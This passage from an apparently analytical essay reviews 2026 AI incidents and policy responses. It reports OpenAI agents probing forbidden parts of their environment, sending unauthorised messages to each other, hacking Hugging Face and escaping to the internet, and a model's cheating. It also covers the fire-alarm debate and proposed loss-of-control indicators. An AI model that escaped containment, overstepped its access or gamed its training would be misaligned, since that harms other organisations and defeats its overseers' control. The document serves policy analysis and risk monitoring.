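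OpenAI even had the data for a trend, but as with the smooth measures of GPT-3's arithmetic, nobody had yet thought to plot it. When the company went back over a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. OpenAI measured these rates only after the attack, with a monitoring system it had improved using what it knew by then.

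Much of what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore cannot show whether the company missed other signs before that week.

### What governments did

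When the American government received several of these warnings, its agency for acting on them had been weakened. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect the country's computer networks. Semafor reported in May that CISA had had no permanent director since President Trump's second term began, and that a third of its staff had left in the term's first five months. The administration's budget proposals would have cut its funding further.

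In late May Trump was about to sign an order asking companies to submit new models for government review before release, but he dropped it within hours of the ceremony because he worried that it would hold back business. *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* (Easterly, 2026) reports that he signed a similar order with a shorter review soon afterwards. The order of 2 June asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access, and directs CISA and the National Security Agency to set the level of hacking ability at which a model qualifies. That level is the danger threshold that the public trends lacked, but the agencies are to set it in classified settings, so outsiders will not be able to compare it with a published score.

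This order came nearly six weeks before the intrusion, so officials responded to the spring's evidence before an emergency. It would not have prevented the attack, because the review takes place before release and OpenAI never intended to release the research model.

In August the administration declined to publish its framework for regulating access to frontier models, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*. Axios reported in mid-September that Trump thought a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors but that no court can enforce.

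The accord has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. The four firms plan to publish findings, which could make some internal trends public. However, OpenAI chooses the evaluators, and it announced the agreement around the time California sued it. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

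### What the companies did

Companies acted faster than governments, partly because they knew more. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners before outsiders had published any results for it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI restricted access to the research model and delayed its largest training runs.

These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November policy statement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training by 23 October, with tighter security and no internet access.

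OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This will help once someone decides to give the order. In the summer, that decision came about seven weeks after staff's first observation, so recognising the danger took far longer than stopping the output would have.

Anthropic's delay in the autumn is a clearer case of acting on a general warning. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that smaller research runs continued. Six weeks is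 a small fraction of the time needed to repair the world's software, but the delay is more than a gesture because a competitor gains from every week of it.

In August, more than 100 signatories published an open letter saying that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon face AI-enabled attacks. The CBS News headline *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* names two AI developers among those giving the warning. The technology's developers were thus warning the public about what it could soon do, which had no parallel in the cases of 1941 and 1949.

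### The argument over fire alarms

In 2020 Branwen wrote that there is "no fire alarm" for human-level machine intelligence, borrowing the phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay begins with a 1960s experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. People who were alone reported the smoke about 75 per cent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 per cent of the time.

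He concludes that people fear looking foolish if they react when others stay calm. A fire alarm helps mainly because everyone hears it and knows that the others have too, which makes it acceptable to leave. In his view, artificial general intelligence will never have such an alarm. There may be signs that it is coming, but someone will always be able to argue that they mean something else.

Katja Grace, whose surveys of AI researchers appear in an earlier section, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubts that embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky thinks, and she also doubts that people need an alarm before they will act together. Concern can grow gradually as the evidence improves and as people who worry early make it easier for others to worry.

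The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better in some respects. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", and both it and Anthropic slowed some of their work without proof that a catastrophe was near. Embarrassment also seems to explain little of what went wrong inside OpenAI. The staff who received the 27 June alert did investigate it, and those who handled the outage a week later lacked information that colleagues had. Trump's stated objection to the first review order was its cost to business, and an alarm that everyone heard would not settle that disagreement.

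Yudkowsky can reply that the intrusion was still an ambiguous warning. It did little lasting harm, most of the response was voluntary, and AI companies resumed training within weeks. His essay is also about general intelligence, and people disagree about what would count as that, whereas a break-in is easy to recognise once found. The gradual process Grace describes seems real, but it offers safety only if concern grows at least as fast as the danger, which is difficult when hacking ability doubles every few months.

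### Two proposals for a warning system

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a remedy in an August opinion article, also available as Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She compares the year's incidents with the reports that American agencies received before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which nobody connected. She thinks the AI incidents are easy to dismiss because they did no great harm.

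Easterly proposes an AI risks council that would meet every week. Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and freely downloadable models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence is, and what to do if it were true. They would send a classified assessment to one White House official, who could order more tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says this needs no new agency or law.

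The proposal addresses the right weakness, because it would bring together people who each hold part of the evidence and make one person responsible for acting on it. A council meeting in June might have connected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating with its skill at hacking. But the council could have discussed only what the companies brought to it, and OpenAI's own leaders had not grasped what their staff had seen in May. A group that looks for the worst plausible story every week will also raise many false alarms. These would be tolerable if the usual response were an extra test, but hard to sustain if it were to stop a training run. The 111 false alerts from the network that detected the Soviet bomb were manageable because each took little effort to check.

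The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had proposed a more formal system in February. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method called indications and warning from intelligence agencies. Analysts list beforehand the behaviour that would point to a danger (indicators) and then record each documented case of it (indications). The paper names seven indicators that people may be losing control of AI:

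- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- deception
- efforts to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

It then sets out a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the indicators seen |
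| 1 | Seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale |

This system tracks how models behave rather than how capable they are, so it covers what benchmark trends leave out. Analysts choose the indicators in advance, which makes them less likely to explain away an awkward case, as the CIA's analysts did with the calcium from Bitterfeld. If OpenAI had been keeping such a record, it would have counted the forbidden internet access in May as acquiring resources without permission.

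The levels are harder to apply. According to the paper, researchers had already seen all seven indicators, some of them in real use, so the level was already 2 or higher when the paper came out. The attack on Hugging Face began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company's working systems, which suggests level 4. The paper also leaves specific countermeasures to later publications, so an official who was sure that the level had risen from 2 to 3 would still have to decide how to respond.
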